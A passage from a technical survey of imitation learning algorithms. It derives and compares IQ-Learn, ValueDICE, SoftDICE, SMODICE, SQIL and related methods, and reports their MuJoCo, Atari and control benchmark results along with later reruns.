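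The uniqueness result also requires a strongly convex penalty, because without one many Q-functions do equally well. Kang shows this by adding a function f(s) to Q. The expert's average reward rises by (1 − γ)E[f(s₀)] and the start-state term falls by the same amount, so the objective does not change. Only the penalty distinguishes between the resulting shaped rewards.

A more basic objection concerns the order of optimization. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, remove the entropy and the penalty from IQ-Learn's objective and obtain

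E_ρE[Q(s,a) − Σ_a' π(a'|s)Q(s,a')].

If the policy responds optimally to each Q, as in IQ-Learn, the sum becomes max_a' Q(s,a'). This function of Q has kinks wherever two actions tie. Its maximum is zero, which a Q-function that is zero everywhere attains without carrying any information about the expert. The problem needs entropy and regularization to be useful. Entropy also smooths the kinks, but only slightly at weights such as 0.01, where log-sum-exp is close to an ordinary maximum.

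Moulin and colleagues instead choose the Q that maximizes the expression above for the current policy, and improve the policy in small steps. When Q is the learner's true Q-function, the expression equals the normalized difference in return between expert and learner. So if no Q-function in a class containing the true one makes the expression larger than ε, the learner's normalized return is within ε of the expert's. Moulin and colleagues see no comparable way to bound the performance of the policy that IQ-Learn returns. Their algorithm, SPOIL, has a guarantee when the Q-functions of all policies are linear in known features. The number of samples it needs grows as 1/ε² and does not depend on how complicated the expert's policy is.

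### The two algorithms

With a finite set of actions, IQ-Learn trains a single Q-network. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of expert transitions (s,a,s'). In the online version, also draw a batch from the replay buffer, a store of the learner's past transitions.
2. Compute V for each state as the log of the summed exponentials of the network's outputs.
3. Compute Q(s,a) − γV(s') for the expert transitions, apply φ and average. Subtract an estimate of (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)].
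4. Change the network's weights by one gradient step that increases the result.

Ordinary soft Q-learning receives a reward r and moves Q(s,a) toward r + γV(s'). IQ-Learn receives no reward and instead estimates it as Q(s,a) − γV(s'). According to Garg and colleagues, this change takes fewer than 15 lines of code in a standard implementation.

With continuous actions, the algorithm trains a second network for the policy because V cannot be computed exactly. Soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning method, does the same. Each round updates Q once, using actions drawn from the current policy to estimate V^π, and updates the policy once to increase the average of Q(s,a) − log π(a|s), which brings π closer to π_Q.

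The continuous version is closer to GAIL, since it also alternates between two networks, one of which maximizes J while the other usually lowers it. It still differs from GAIL because the policy has a known target for each Q, and the policy step moves toward that target even where J is badly behaved. Garg and colleagues also needed further stabilizers. They used target networks, which are slowly updated copies of the Q-network. In their MuJoCo experiments, they also changed the objective they had analysed by applying the reward penalty to the learner's states as well as the expert's.

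### Estimating the start-state term

The most direct way to estimate E[V(s₀)] is to average V over the first states of the demonstrations, but a single demonstration has only one first state. Garg and colleagues found that the network overfits, lowering V at the start states without learning useful values elsewhere.

The flow identity lets us instead average V(s) − γV(s') over transitions from any policy with the same initial state distribution. The online version draws half of these transitions from the replay buffer and half from the demonstrations. The buffer contains data from many earlier policies, which is fine because a mixture of valid occupancy measures is also valid.

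The offline version uses expert transitions alone. With the χ² penalty, the γV(s') terms outside the square cancel, and the method maximizes

E_ρE[Q(s,a) − V(s)] − (1/4α) E_ρE[(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')])²].

The first term is the log-likelihood that behavioral cloning maximizes, so the two methods differ only in the penalty. Garg and colleagues note that the formula also matches the objective of conservative Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning method, when all rewards are set to zero.

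In practice, the replacement provides additional samples but also changes the objective. Replay buffers usually sample stored transitions uniformly, without the weights γ^t that define a discounted occupancy measure. Summing V(s) − γV(s') over an episode then gives V(s₀) − γV(s_T), plus 1 − γ times the sum of the values of the states in between. In a long episode, these intermediate states dominate the total. Training therefore lowers the values of all the visited states instead of only the first, which may explain part of the improvement in stability.

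*RIZE* (Karimi and Ebadzadeh, 2025) compares both estimates in a method derived from IQ-Learn. Replay samples worked better on three simpler simulated robots, but averaging over start states was more robust on the humanoid, the hardest task tested.

### Several agents

*Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2024) extends the method to teams. A single Q-function for the whole team becomes unmanageable because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents; five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. Training each agent separately avoids this, but each agent's environment then changes as its teammates learn. The paper's algorithm, MIFQ, gives each agent a local Q-function based on what that agent observes, and uses this function to compute a local value and reward. Two mixing networks,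 whose weights depend on the state of the whole game, combine these into a team value and a team reward for the IQ-Learn objective. The training problem remains convex in the local Q-values if the mixing networks are convex and non-decreasing, a condition similar to the one on φ. After training, each agent acts on its own Q-function. Bui and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on StarCraft combat, a gold-mining game and simple particle environments.

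### The 2021 experiments

Garg and colleagues tested offline learning on three small control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm and landing a spacecraft. They trained experts by reinforcement learning, recorded 1,000 demonstrations, and gave each method between 1 and 15 of them. To make the task harder, they kept only every 20th step, or every 5th for the lander, so a full 500-step pole demonstration provided 25 examples. They repeated each test with ten random seeds and 300 trial episodes. With a single demonstration, IQ-Learn matched the expert on the two-link arm and came close on the pole. It did better than cloning, ValueDICE (an earlier method that also learns a Q-function) and two other offline methods on all three problems.

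The best-known results come from the physics simulator MuJoCo, where the learner had one complete demonstration and could act in the environment. DAC is a variant of GAIL that reuses old data.

| Simulated robot | GAIL | DAC | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,305 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,080 | 4,081 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 4,108 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
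| Ant | 2,299 | 1,438 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 381 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

IQ-Learn reached 98% of the expert's return on the humanoid, compared with 12% for ValueDICE. The gaps were smaller with ten demonstrations. ValueDICE then reached at least 83% of the expert's return on the other four robots, but on the humanoid it scored 2,001, compared with 2,057 for cloning, 5,288 for IQ-Learn and 372 for GAIL. Ho and Ermon had trained GAIL to expert level on a humanoid, so its low score here probably reflects the amount of data and training more than GAIL's general ability.

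For Atari games, where the input is an image of the screen, the learner had 20 demonstrations and could play the game.

| Game | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19 | 21 |
| Breakout | 320 | 376 |
| Space Invaders | 807 | 823 |
| BeamRider | 3,025 | 4,295 |
| Seaquest | 2,349 | 2,393 |
| Q*bert | 12,940 | 11,496 |

On a scale from random to expert play, these scores were three to seven times those of SQIL, which gives a fixed reward of 1 for expert transitions and 0 for the learner's own. IQ-Learn converged after about 300,000 steps, while GAIL and ValueDICE still played almost at random after a million.

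In other tests, IQ-Learn did much better when it could act in the environment. In one, the demonstrations began with the lander in the top middle of the screen, but the learner started in the top left corner. The offline learner flew off the screen. The online learner first moved to the middle and then landed as the expert did, with an average return of 250. In another test, a robot arm had to reach a target that moved between episodes, and the expert scored about 990. With 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn scored 325 offline and 735 online. With 50, the online version reached 927, compared with 440 for GAIL and 325 for cloning.

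A small constructed environment shows why online interaction can outperform cloning. The expert's action in the first state leads to either of two states with equal probability, and the only demonstration includes just one of them. Cloning has no example of what to do in the other state and earned 54 of 100 possible points. Online IQ-Learn earned all 100 because the learner visits the missing state and can discover which action leads back to the states the expert visited. SQIL also earned 100, so the benefit of online interaction here does not depend on inverting a Bellman equation.

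Garg and colleagues also tried learning without the expert's actions, using a modified objective that averages over the learner's own actions in the states the expert visited. On the hopper task, this scored 2,507 with one demonstration and 3,465 with ten, compared with the expert's 3,533. To test reward inference, they compared IQ-Learn with classical maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in a grid world. The two methods inferred very similar rewards, and IQ-Learn was more than three times as fast. On the hopper, IQ-Learn's implied rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards.

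### Later reruns

The method's developers produced the 2021 results, and the table for experiments with a single demonstration gives no range across seeds. Developers of competing methods did most of the later reruns, and they have a different interest in the outcome.

Karimi and Ebadzadeh ran the official IQ-Learn code on four of the five robots, leaving out the hopper, with 3 and 10 demonstrations and five seeds. They tested three earlier methods: IQ-Learn, SQIL and LS-IQ, a later variant of IQ-Learn. Only IQ-Learn was competitive with their own method. On the humanoid, however, it did not reach expert level with either number of demonstrations, which conflicts with the 2021 score of 5,288 from ten demonstrations. They kept the original settings for ten demonstrations, and their main comparison plots only the best quarter of episode returns, so neither retuning nor a few bad runs obviously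 explains the conflict. The humanoid result is the most striking one in the 2021 paper, and it now looks less dependable than the results on the simpler robots.

The offline results have held up better. Moulin and colleagues repeated the three small control tasks with the original expert data and ten seeds. SPOIL performed about as well as IQ-Learn and better than cloning, which supports the earlier ranking. They compared each method's best policy from training, so their test doesn't show whether IQ-Learn sustains that performance.

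IQ-Learn performed poorly on Atari when *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) tested it with only 10% of a demonstration that covered a single life in the game. Garg and colleagues had used 20 full demonstrations, so this result shows a limit of the method but does not contradict their scores.

By 2026 researchers were using IQ-Learn as a standard component on new problems. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) uses it as one of the baselines for simulated robots navigating mazes, with three seeds per task. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) trains a Q-function on expert placements and extracts a reward from it as Q(s,a) − γV(s'). Each placement action has a single known outcome, so the formula gives the reward without sampling error. Neither study repeats the 2021 benchmarks, so the disagreement over the humanoid remains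 open.

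## Distribution-correction estimation for imitation

Two years before IQ-Learn, *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson, 2019) introduced ValueDICE, which also replaces the reward with a value function. The method is based on distribution-correction estimation (DICE), a technique for estimating ratios of occupancy measures from data that another policy collected. ValueDICE, one of the baselines in IQ-Learn's experiments, uses nearly the same change of variables as IQ-Learn but has no entropy term, so comparing the two shows what the entropy term contributes.

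### Why matching seems to need fresh data

To match the expert's occupancy measure, a learner must identify the state-action pairs it visits too often. These depend on its own occupancy measure ρ, which changes with every policy update. GAIL's discriminator compares the expert's pairs with the learner's, so the learner must collect new pairs from the environment after each update.

DAC, the variant of GAIL that reuses old data, trains its discriminator on the whole replay buffer. This requires far less interaction with the environment, but the discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of the learner's past policies. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that the method no longer guarantees that the current policy will match the expert, especially when the buffer's distribution is far from the current policy's.

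DICE avoids the problem by rewriting the average over the learner's visits. An earlier method, DualDICE, did this to evaluate a fixed policy from data that other policies had collected. It wrote the averaged function as the current value minus the expected discounted value one step later, so the average telescopes to one over the start states. ValueDICE does the same for a policy that is still learning.

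### Deriving ValueDICE

ValueDICE minimizes the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(ρ ‖ ρ_E) = E_ρ[log(ρ/ρ_E)]. The average is over the learner's visits, so the divergence is large when the learner goes where the expert rarely does. The derivation starts from the Donsker–Varadhan formula:

KL(ρ ‖ ρ_E) = max over x of E_ρ[x(s,a)] − log E_ρE[exp x(s,a)].

To prove the formula, we multiply ρ_E by exp x, for any function x, and divide by E_ρE[exp x] so that the result sums to 1. The divergence from ρ to this new distribution is KL(ρ ‖ ρ_E) − E_ρ[x] + log E_ρE[exp x]. A divergence is never negative, so the right side of the formula can't exceed the left for any x. The two sides are equal when the new distribution is ρ itself, which happens when x is log(ρ/ρ_E) plus any constant. For example, if the expert visits two pairs with weights 0.8 and 0.2 and the learner visits them equally, log(ρ/ρ_E)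 is −0.47 for the first pair and 0.92 for the second, and the divergence KL(ρ ‖ ρ_E) is 0.22.

The term E_ρ[x] still requires the learner's visits. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore substitute

x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γ E[ν(s',a')],

where the policy π draws a' in the next state. For a fixed policy, every bounded x comes from exactly one ν, by the same matrix inversion that makes T^π a bijection. Applying the flow identity to the mean of ν over the policy's actions gives E_ρ[x] = (1 − γ)E[ν(s₀,a₀)], and the imitation problem becomes

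min over π, max over ν of (1 − γ)E[ν(s₀,a₀)] − log E_ρE[exp(ν(s,a) − γE[ν(s',a')])].

The paper reverses the sign, which turns this into a max-min problem. The states and actions s, a and s' come from the demonstrations, while a₀ and a' come from the current policy. With the best ν, the objective equals the exact divergence between the current policy and the expert, but no term requires running that policy in the environment.

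The best ν satisfies ν(s,a) = log(ρ/ρ_E) + γE[ν(s',a')], so it is a Q-function that adds up costs instead of rewards. The cost of a state-action pair, log(ρ/ρ_E), is positive if the learner visits the pair more than the expert does. The policy update shifts probability toward actions with low ν, which replaces a separate reinforcement learning algorithm. In practice, training alternates between small steps on ν and on π, as in GAIL.

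### ValueDICE and IQ-Learn compared

Reversing the sign of ν makes the comparison easier. With Q = −ν, ValueDICE solves

min over π, max over Q of −log E_ρE[exp(−r(s,a))] − (1 − γ)E[Q(s₀,a₀)], where r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[Q(s',a')].

| | ValueDICE, with Q = −ν | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|
| Implied reward r | Q(s,a) − γE[Q(s',a')] | Q(s,a) − γE[V^π(s')] |
| Expert term | −log E_ρE[exp(−r)] | E_ρE[φ(r)] |
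| Start-state term | −(1 − γ)E[Q(s₀,a₀)] | −(1 − γ)E[V^π(s₀)] |
| Entropy bonus | none | part of V^π |
| Divergence | reverse Kullback–Leibler | set by φ, usually χ² |
| Policy update | gradient steps that lower the objective | toward the soft-optimal policy for Q |

ValueDICE needs an adversarial policy update because its objective has no entropy bonus. For a fixed Q, the policy that minimizes the objective always takes the action with the highest Q-value. If this policy were substituted into the objective, as IQ-Learn does with the soft-optimal policy, a Q-function that is zero everywhere would attain the maximum. Moulin and colleagues found the same problem in IQ-Learn without entropy and a penalty. ValueDICE avoids it by keeping the policy as a separate network and fitting ν to the current policy.

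As in GAIL, the implied reward disappears once the learner matches the expert, because the log ratio is then zero everywhere and ν is constant. Arenz and Neumann (2020) observe in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* that adversarial rewards in general are specific to the current policy. In IQ-Learn, the entropy bonus still favors random actions, so some reward must remain to offset it.

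The Donsker–Varadhan formula has one practical advantage. Adding a constant to x changes both of its terms equally, so ν can settle at any level. The usual conjugate form of the same divergence lacks this freedom, so a perfect match requires a reward of −1 at every step. Kostrikov and colleagues mention that the conjugate form performed poorly in their first experiments. This constant may explain that result, as well as the poor performance of the reverse Kullback–Leibler version of IQ-Learn.

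### What ValueDICE achieved

Kostrikov and colleagues first tested their method on a small ring of states where the learner can move in either direction. The demonstrations covered only three neighboring states, but the learned policy moved the learner back toward them from everywhere on the ring, including the states missing from the demonstrations, where behavioral cloning has no basis for choosing actions.

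The ValueDICE experiments on the MuJoCo robots used Ho and Ermon's demonstrations and ten random seeds. With one demonstration, ValueDICE matched or outperformed DAC on every robot except the walker, where its final policy was slightly worse, while behavioral cloning usually fell short of the expert. With ten demonstrations, ValueDICE learned faster than DAC on every task, but cloning also reached expert performance, so environment access wasn't needed to match the expert. ValueDICE also outperformed cloning when given one demonstration and no environment access, although later work found that its offline version reduces to cloning.

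These results depended on several additions to the derived objective. Kostrikov and colleagues penalized large gradients of ν, regularized the policy network and used a learning rate 100 times smaller for the policy than for ν. They also treated every state in a trajectory as a possible start state, because discounting otherwise gives late states almost no weight.

### Biased estimates and a changed objective

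*SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) argues that ValueDICE's training procedure does not optimize the objective it was derived from. One reason is that the objective takes the logarithm of an average over all of the expert's data, but each training step estimates that average from a small batch. Suppose exp x is 0.1 for half the data and 1.9 for the other half. The true average is 1, so its logarithm is 0, but estimates of the logarithm have a mean of −0.42 with batches of two and −0.83 with batches of one. The gradient is also biased. With a batch of one, the logarithm cancels the exponential, so the gradient gives every pair the same weight. Larger batches reduce the bias.

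They do not remove the bias from random next states. If ν(s,a) is 0, γ is 0.9 and the next state has a ν of 1 or −1 with equal probability, then x is 0 and exp x is 1. Estimating exp x from a single transition instead gives exp(−0.9) or exp(0.9), which average 1.43. The χ² penalty in IQ-Learn has a similar bias. Kostrikov and colleagues knew about both biases and got good results while ignoring them. However, their MuJoCo benchmarks have deterministic physics, so they could not show how much random next states matter.

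The replay buffer is more contentious. When demonstrations are few, ValueDICE mixes a fraction α of buffer data into both distributions and minimizes

KL((1 − α)ρ + αρ_B ‖ (1 − α)ρ_E + αρ_B),

where ρ_B is the distribution of the buffer and α is 0.1. (ReCOIL, a later offline method, also matches mixtures.) Kostrikov and colleagues state that the expert's policy remains optimal for any α below 1. Sun, Mahajan and colleagues reply that the new divergence is at most (1 − α)KL(ρ ‖ ρ_E), so minimizing it is a weaker goal and does not guarantee that the learner recovers the expert's policy.

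Kostrikov and colleagues are right that mixing leaves the exact minimum unchanged, since the mixtures are equal only when ρ equals ρ_E. The objection matters when the match is imperfect. Suppose the learner spends 10% of its time on a state-action pair the expert never visits, and that pair makes up half of the buffer. The original divergence is infinite, whereas the mixed one can be as low as 0.06. The finite value is easier to optimize, but it penalizes a substantial deviation only slightly.

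Sun, Mahajan and colleagues also object to how ValueDICE handles the ends of episodes. If an episode stops after T steps, the telescoping sum has a leftover term, (1 − γ)γ^T E[ν(s_T,a_T)]. At γ = 0.99, γ^T is about 0.00004 after 1,000 steps but 0.37 after 100, so the error matters mainly when episodes end early.

### SoftDICE

SoftDICE replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the Wasserstein-1 distance, whose objective contains neither a logarithm nor an exponential of an expectation. It solves

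min over π, max over f of E_ρE[f(s,a) − γf(s',a') + β log π(a'|s')] − (1 − γ)E[f(s₀,a₀)],

where f must not change too quickly and β is the weight on entropy. At the end of an episode, the term γf(s',a') is set to zero. The objective is close to IQ-Learn's without a reward penalty, with f in place of Q. SoftDICE leaves the entropy out of the start-state term and trains the policy by gradient steps.

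In tests with one demonstration, no environment access and five seeds, SoftDICE reached expert performance on the ant, half-cheetah and hopper within 50,000 gradient updates. Cloning failed on every robot. ValueDICE's performance on the ant and half-cheetah dropped sharply as training went on, while SoftDICE's stayed near the expert's. ValueDICE and SoftDICE also failed on the walker, though SoftDICE succeeded there with more demonstrations.

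These results do not show that biased gradients caused ValueDICE's decline. When Sun, Mahajan and colleagues removed the entropy term from SoftDICE on the ant task, its performance dropped much as ValueDICE's had. Entropy is not the whole explanation either, because adding it to ValueDICE did not raise performance to SoftDICE's level. They also tuned SoftDICE's entropy weight but ran ValueDICE with its original settings, and they compared SoftDICE with no other offline methods.

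### Removing the adversarial update

Arenz and Neumann instead change the policy update. Their method, O-NAIL, keeps ValueDICE's procedure for fitting ν but updates the policy against a target that stays fixed during the update. Let π̃ be the policy before an update and ρ̃ its occupancy measure. For any new policy π,

KL(ρ ‖ ρ_E) = E_ρ[log(ρ̃/ρ_E)] + KL(ρ ‖ ρ̃).

The last term is hard to estimate, so Arenz and Neumann replace it with a penalty on the difference between the two policies, intending to obtain an upper bound on the divergence. Minimizing this bound means maximizing

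E_ρ[log(ρ_E/ρ̃) − log(π/π̃)].

The ratio ρ_E/ρ̃ depends only on the old policy, so the learner solves an ordinary entropy-regularized problem with a fixed reward. For each state, the target policy is proportional to π̃(a|s) exp(−ν(s,a)). Arenz and Neumann conclude that any improvement on this objective brings the learner closer to the expert, even if one update changes the policy a lot.

However, the penalty in this objective appears to be too small. One early action can change every later visit, so KL(ρ ‖ ρ̃) can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times the average difference between the policies. Suppose the learner makes a single choice between two actions, each of which leads to its own absorbing state. The expert picks the first action 60% of the time, the old policy picks it 50% of the time, and γ is 0.99. Always picking the first action raises the objective from −0.02 to 0.18, but it also raises the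 divergence from the expert from 0.02 to 0.51. Multiplying the penalty by 1/(1 − γ) restores the bound, and the best policy then picks the first action 60% of the time. The target becomes π̃(a|s) exp(−(1 − γ)ν(s,a)), which shrinks the exponent a hundredfold, so the corrected guarantee still limits how far the policy can move in each update.

Arenz and Neumann tested O-NAIL offline on four MuJoCo robots, drawing demonstrations from a set of 50 and running ten trials per setting. On the half-cheetah, O-NAIL used 1,000 updates of ν and 10,000 of the policy per round, compared with 5 and 1 for ValueDICE. O-NAIL outperformed both ValueDICE and cloning. They caution against reading this as a practical advantage, because they left out regularization that may help both methods. They also initialized the policies by cloning. From a random start, O-NAIL failed to learn with the chosen settings, while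 ValueDICE performed about as well as before.

### Dependence on the source of the demonstrations

ValueDICE can also be sensitive to which algorithm trained the expert. Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)*, gave it 20 half-cheetah demonstrations from each of four reinforcement learning algorithms. ValueDICE learned quickly from the expert trained with TRPO, which produces stochastic policies, but did worse with the other three. With the DDPG expert, whose policy was deterministic, it stopped improving after about 50,000 steps and never reached expert performance.

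Deterministic experts are difficult for any method based on density ratios. With continuous actions, such an expert puts all its probability on one action per state, so a learner with any randomness has an infinite divergence from it. The derivation of ValueDICE assumes that log(ρ/ρ_E) is bounded, which rules this case out. Determinism cannot explain the whole result, because ValueDICE also did worse with an expert trained by soft actor-critic, whose policies are stochastic. The comparison covers only one robot.

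D2-Imitation avoids density ratios. It first trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's actions from random actions in the same states. The learner then acts in the environment. If the classifier gives an action at least a 0.8 probability of being the expert's, the transition is added to the buffer of demonstrations with a reward of 1. Otherwise it goes into a second buffer with a reward of 0. A standard algorithm for deterministic policies learns from both buffers. The classifier stays fixed during this training, so the rule for assigning rewards does too.

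D2-Imitation performed more consistently than ValueDICE across the four sets of demonstrations. Sun, Devlin and colleagues also compared D2-Imitation with DAC after 50,000 steps on four other tasks.

| Task | D2-Imitation | DAC | Cloning | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 134 | 1,000 |
| Mountain car | −0.045 | −0.085 | −0.159 | −0.050 |
| Bipedal walker | 308 | 298 | −106 | 302 |
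| Lunar lander | −35 | −73 | −76 | 181 |

It took about 25 to 29 minutes per task, compared with 41 to 49 for DAC. Neither method had learned to land the spacecraft by then. When Sun, Devlin and colleagues removed the classifier and gave all of the learner's own transitions a reward of 0, performance soon leveled off or collapsed.

### Adding a dataset of mixed quality

Offline methods that use only a few demonstrations have little information about states the expert did not visit. Larger datasets of unknown quality are often easier to obtain. In one standard test on the hopper, the learner receives one trajectory labeled as expert and an unlabeled dataset that mixes 200 expert trajectories with 2,000 from a random policy. Behavioral cloning on the whole dataset would mostly imitate the random policy, so the learner must work out which actions to copy.

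Kim, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *DemoDICE*, address this problem. Write ρ_D for the distribution of the large dataset. As *CEIL* (2023) presents the objective, DemoDICE minimizes KL(ρ ‖ ρ_E) + αKL(ρ ‖ ρ_D), which keeps the learner close to both the expert and the dataset. Rearranging the terms turns this into a reinforcement learning problem:

max over π of E_ρ[log(ρ_E/ρ_D)] − (1 + α)KL(ρ ‖ ρ_D).

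The reward log(ρ_E/ρ_D) compares two fixed datasets, so it does not change during policy training, and a classifier can learn it once beforehand. *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) describes the remaining stages as training a value network and then training a policy through weighted behavioral cloning. Kim and colleagues attribute the method's stability to replacing the min-max problem with a convex one.

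### SMODICE step by step

Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching*, extend this approach to experts whose actions are unknown. Their method, SMODICE, matches only the states that the expert visits. It minimizes an upper bound on the divergence between the two state distributions:

KL(ρ(s) ‖ ρ_E(s)) ≤ −E_ρ[log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_D(s))] + KL(ρ(s,a) ‖ ρ_D(s,a)).

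The two sides would be equal if the last term were KL(ρ(s) ‖ ρ_D(s)). Including the actions can only increase that term, so the right side is an upper bound. The bound still holds if a larger f-divergence D_f, such as χ², replaces the term. SMODICE then has three steps.

The ratio ρ_E(s)/ρ_D(s) can be estimated with a classifier c(s) that learns to distinguish the expert's states from the dataset's. With balanced classes, the best classifier outputs ρ_E(s)/(ρ_E(s) + ρ_D(s)), so log(c(s)/(1 − c(s))) gives the reward R(s) = log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_D(s)).

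**Fit the value function.** The learner's occupancy measure should maximize E_ρ[R(s)] − D_f(ρ ‖ ρ_D) and obey the conservation law. Introduce a Lagrange multiplier V(s) for each state's conservation equation and collect the terms that contain ρ. This gives

min over V, max over ρ of (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)] + E_ρ[e(s,a)] − D_f(ρ ‖ ρ_D), where e(s,a) = R(s) + γE[V(s')] − V(s).

The maximum over ρ is a convex conjugate, so the problem becomes

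min over V of (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)] + E_ρD[f⋆(e(s,a))].

The only remaining unknown is V, and the problem is convex in V. We can solve it with start states and transitions from the dataset, without a policy. For a finite environment and the χ²-divergence, Ma and colleagues give a formula for V that requires solving one system of linear equations.

The derivative of f⋆ at e(s,a) gives the ratio w(s,a) = ρ(s,a)/ρ_D(s,a) for the optimal learner. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this ratio is proportional to exp e(s,a). The policy then maximizes E_ρD[w(s,a) log π(a|s)], which is a weighted form of behavioral cloning.

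For example, suppose the learner starts in a state where it can go left or right, and each action leads to its own absorbing state. The expert goes left 90% of the time, the action in the dataset is left 50% of the time, and γ is 0.5. The learner sees the expert's states but not its actions. The start state is equally frequent in the expert's data and the dataset, so its reward is 0. The left state has a reward of log 1.8 = 0.59, and the right state has a reward of log 0.2 = −1.61.

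With the Kullback–Leibler penalty, the optimal V happens to equal these rewards, up to a constant. Going left has e = 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.29, and going right has e = −0.80. The exponentials of these values have a ratio of 3 to 1, which gives weights of 1.5 and 0.5, so weighted cloning goes left 75% of the time. The classifier alone could not produce this result, because it does not distinguish between the two actions in the start state. V carries the information back from the states the actions lead to.

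The learner goes left less often than the expert because the bound also penalizes departures from the dataset's actions. If the dataset went left only 10% of the time, the learner would go left 50% of the time. The gap nearly disappears in this example at γ = 0.99, because the learner makes only one choice and the penalty on it has a weight of 1 − γ. In tasks that require a choice at every step, the penalty applies to every choice.

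Training V before the policy avoids the instability of ValueDICE's adversarial updates, but estimates from single transitions are still biased when next states are random, because f⋆ is convex. The guarantees also require the dataset to cover every state the expert visits, and weighted cloning can only reweight actions in the dataset. Unlike IQ-Learn, SMODICE gets its reward from a separate classifier, so its value function does not determine the reward.

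Ma and colleagues illustrate SMODICE in two grid worlds with data from a random policy. In one, the expert could move diagonally but the learner could not. In the other, the learner received only an example of the goal state. SMODICE found an optimal policy in both. Ma and colleagues also report that it outperformed earlier methods on larger offline benchmarks, using the same settings throughout except for the choice of divergence.

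### When the dataset is poor

The penalty that stabilizes these methods can also limit their performance. *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* (2023) argues that requiring the learner to stay close to the whole dataset is too conservative when most of the data is bad. Its method, RelaxDICE, loosens this requirement. The paper reports an average improvement of more than 30% across 22 settings with highly suboptimal data.

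A simpler alternative omits the value function. *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2022) computes the cloning weights directly from a classifier's outputs, and reports higher returns and faster training than its baselines. This can work when the expert's actions are known, because the classifier can then compare actions within a state. With states alone, it would have the same problem as in the left-or-right example.

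Value-based weights also require data with few gaps, because e(s,a) is computed from the next state. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) notes that several DICE methods handle missing steps in the expert's demonstrations but not in the larger dataset.

Other work changes which behavior the weights favor. In *SafeDICE*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) estimate corrections that exclude behavior labeled as undesirable, and report safer policies without a loss of reward. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) also combines expert and undesirable demonstrations, and *DexDICE* (2026) uses two experts to balance safety and performance. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) applies distribution corrections to cloning from expert data alone. AdaptDICE, the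 method in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, extends the approach to demonstrations from a different domain.

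## Imitation with constant rewards

Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL; Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) runs ordinary soft Q-learning with a fixed reward of 1 for every expert transition and 0 for every transition the learner collects. ValueDICE, SMODICE and IQ-Learn instead estimate how good each state-action pair is, through either a classifier or a value function.

### The algorithm

Before training starts, SQIL fills the replay buffer with the demonstrations, each with a reward of 1, and it never deletes them. The learner acts with the soft-optimal policy for its current Q-function and stores each new transition with a reward of 0. Every update draws half of its batch from the demonstrations D_E and half from the learner's transitions D_L, and takes a gradient step that lowers

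L(Q) = δ²(D_E, 1) + λ δ²(D_L, 0),

where δ²(D, r) is the squared soft Bellman error, the average over D of [Q(s,a) − r − γV(s')]².

The loss pulls the implied reward of a transition, Q(s,a) − γV(s'), toward 1 on the demonstrations and toward 0 on the learner's own data. The weight λ is 1 by default. For continuous actions, soft actor-critic replaces soft Q-learning.

The learner keeps replaying the demonstrations, so it can benefit from the reward for a demonstrated state without reaching that state itself. This matters in tasks with images or continuous states, where the learner may never see exactly the same state twice.

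### Why the learner returns to demonstrated states

Suppose a car is either on or off the road. On the road, it can follow the road, which keeps it there, or swerve off. Off the road, it can return or drift, which keeps it off. The expert always follows the road, so following has a reward of 1 and the other three actions have a reward of 0.

With γ = 0.9, the soft value is 11.70 on the road and 10.94 off it. Returning has no reward of its own, but it leads to the more valuable state, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 11.70 = 10.53. Drifting has a Q-value of 0.9 × 10.94 = 9.84. The soft-optimal policy therefore returns to the road about 67% of the time. With an entropy weight of 0.1 instead of 1, it almost always returns.

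Like cloning, SQIL has no demonstrations for the off-road state, but the learner's own transitions show where each action leads. For this to help, the learner must have tried returning to the road at least once, or tried something similar enough for the network to generalize.

### SQIL as regularized cloning

Reddy and colleagues justify the constant rewards by relating SQIL to the method of Piot and colleagues, which trains a classifier to predict expert actions and penalizes the implied reward. Reddy and colleagues' version, regularized behavioral cloning, maximizes the likelihood of the expert's actions and penalizes the squared implied reward on both the demonstrations and the learner's transitions.

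Write r̂ = Q(s,a) − γV(s') for the implied reward of one expert transition and c for the weight on its penalty. Because log π_Q(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), adding and subtracting γV(s') gives

−log π_Q(a|s) + c r̂² = [V(s) − γV(s')] − r̂ + c r̂².

Completing the square turns the right side into

[V(s) − γV(s')] + c(r̂ − 1/(2c))² − 1/(4c).

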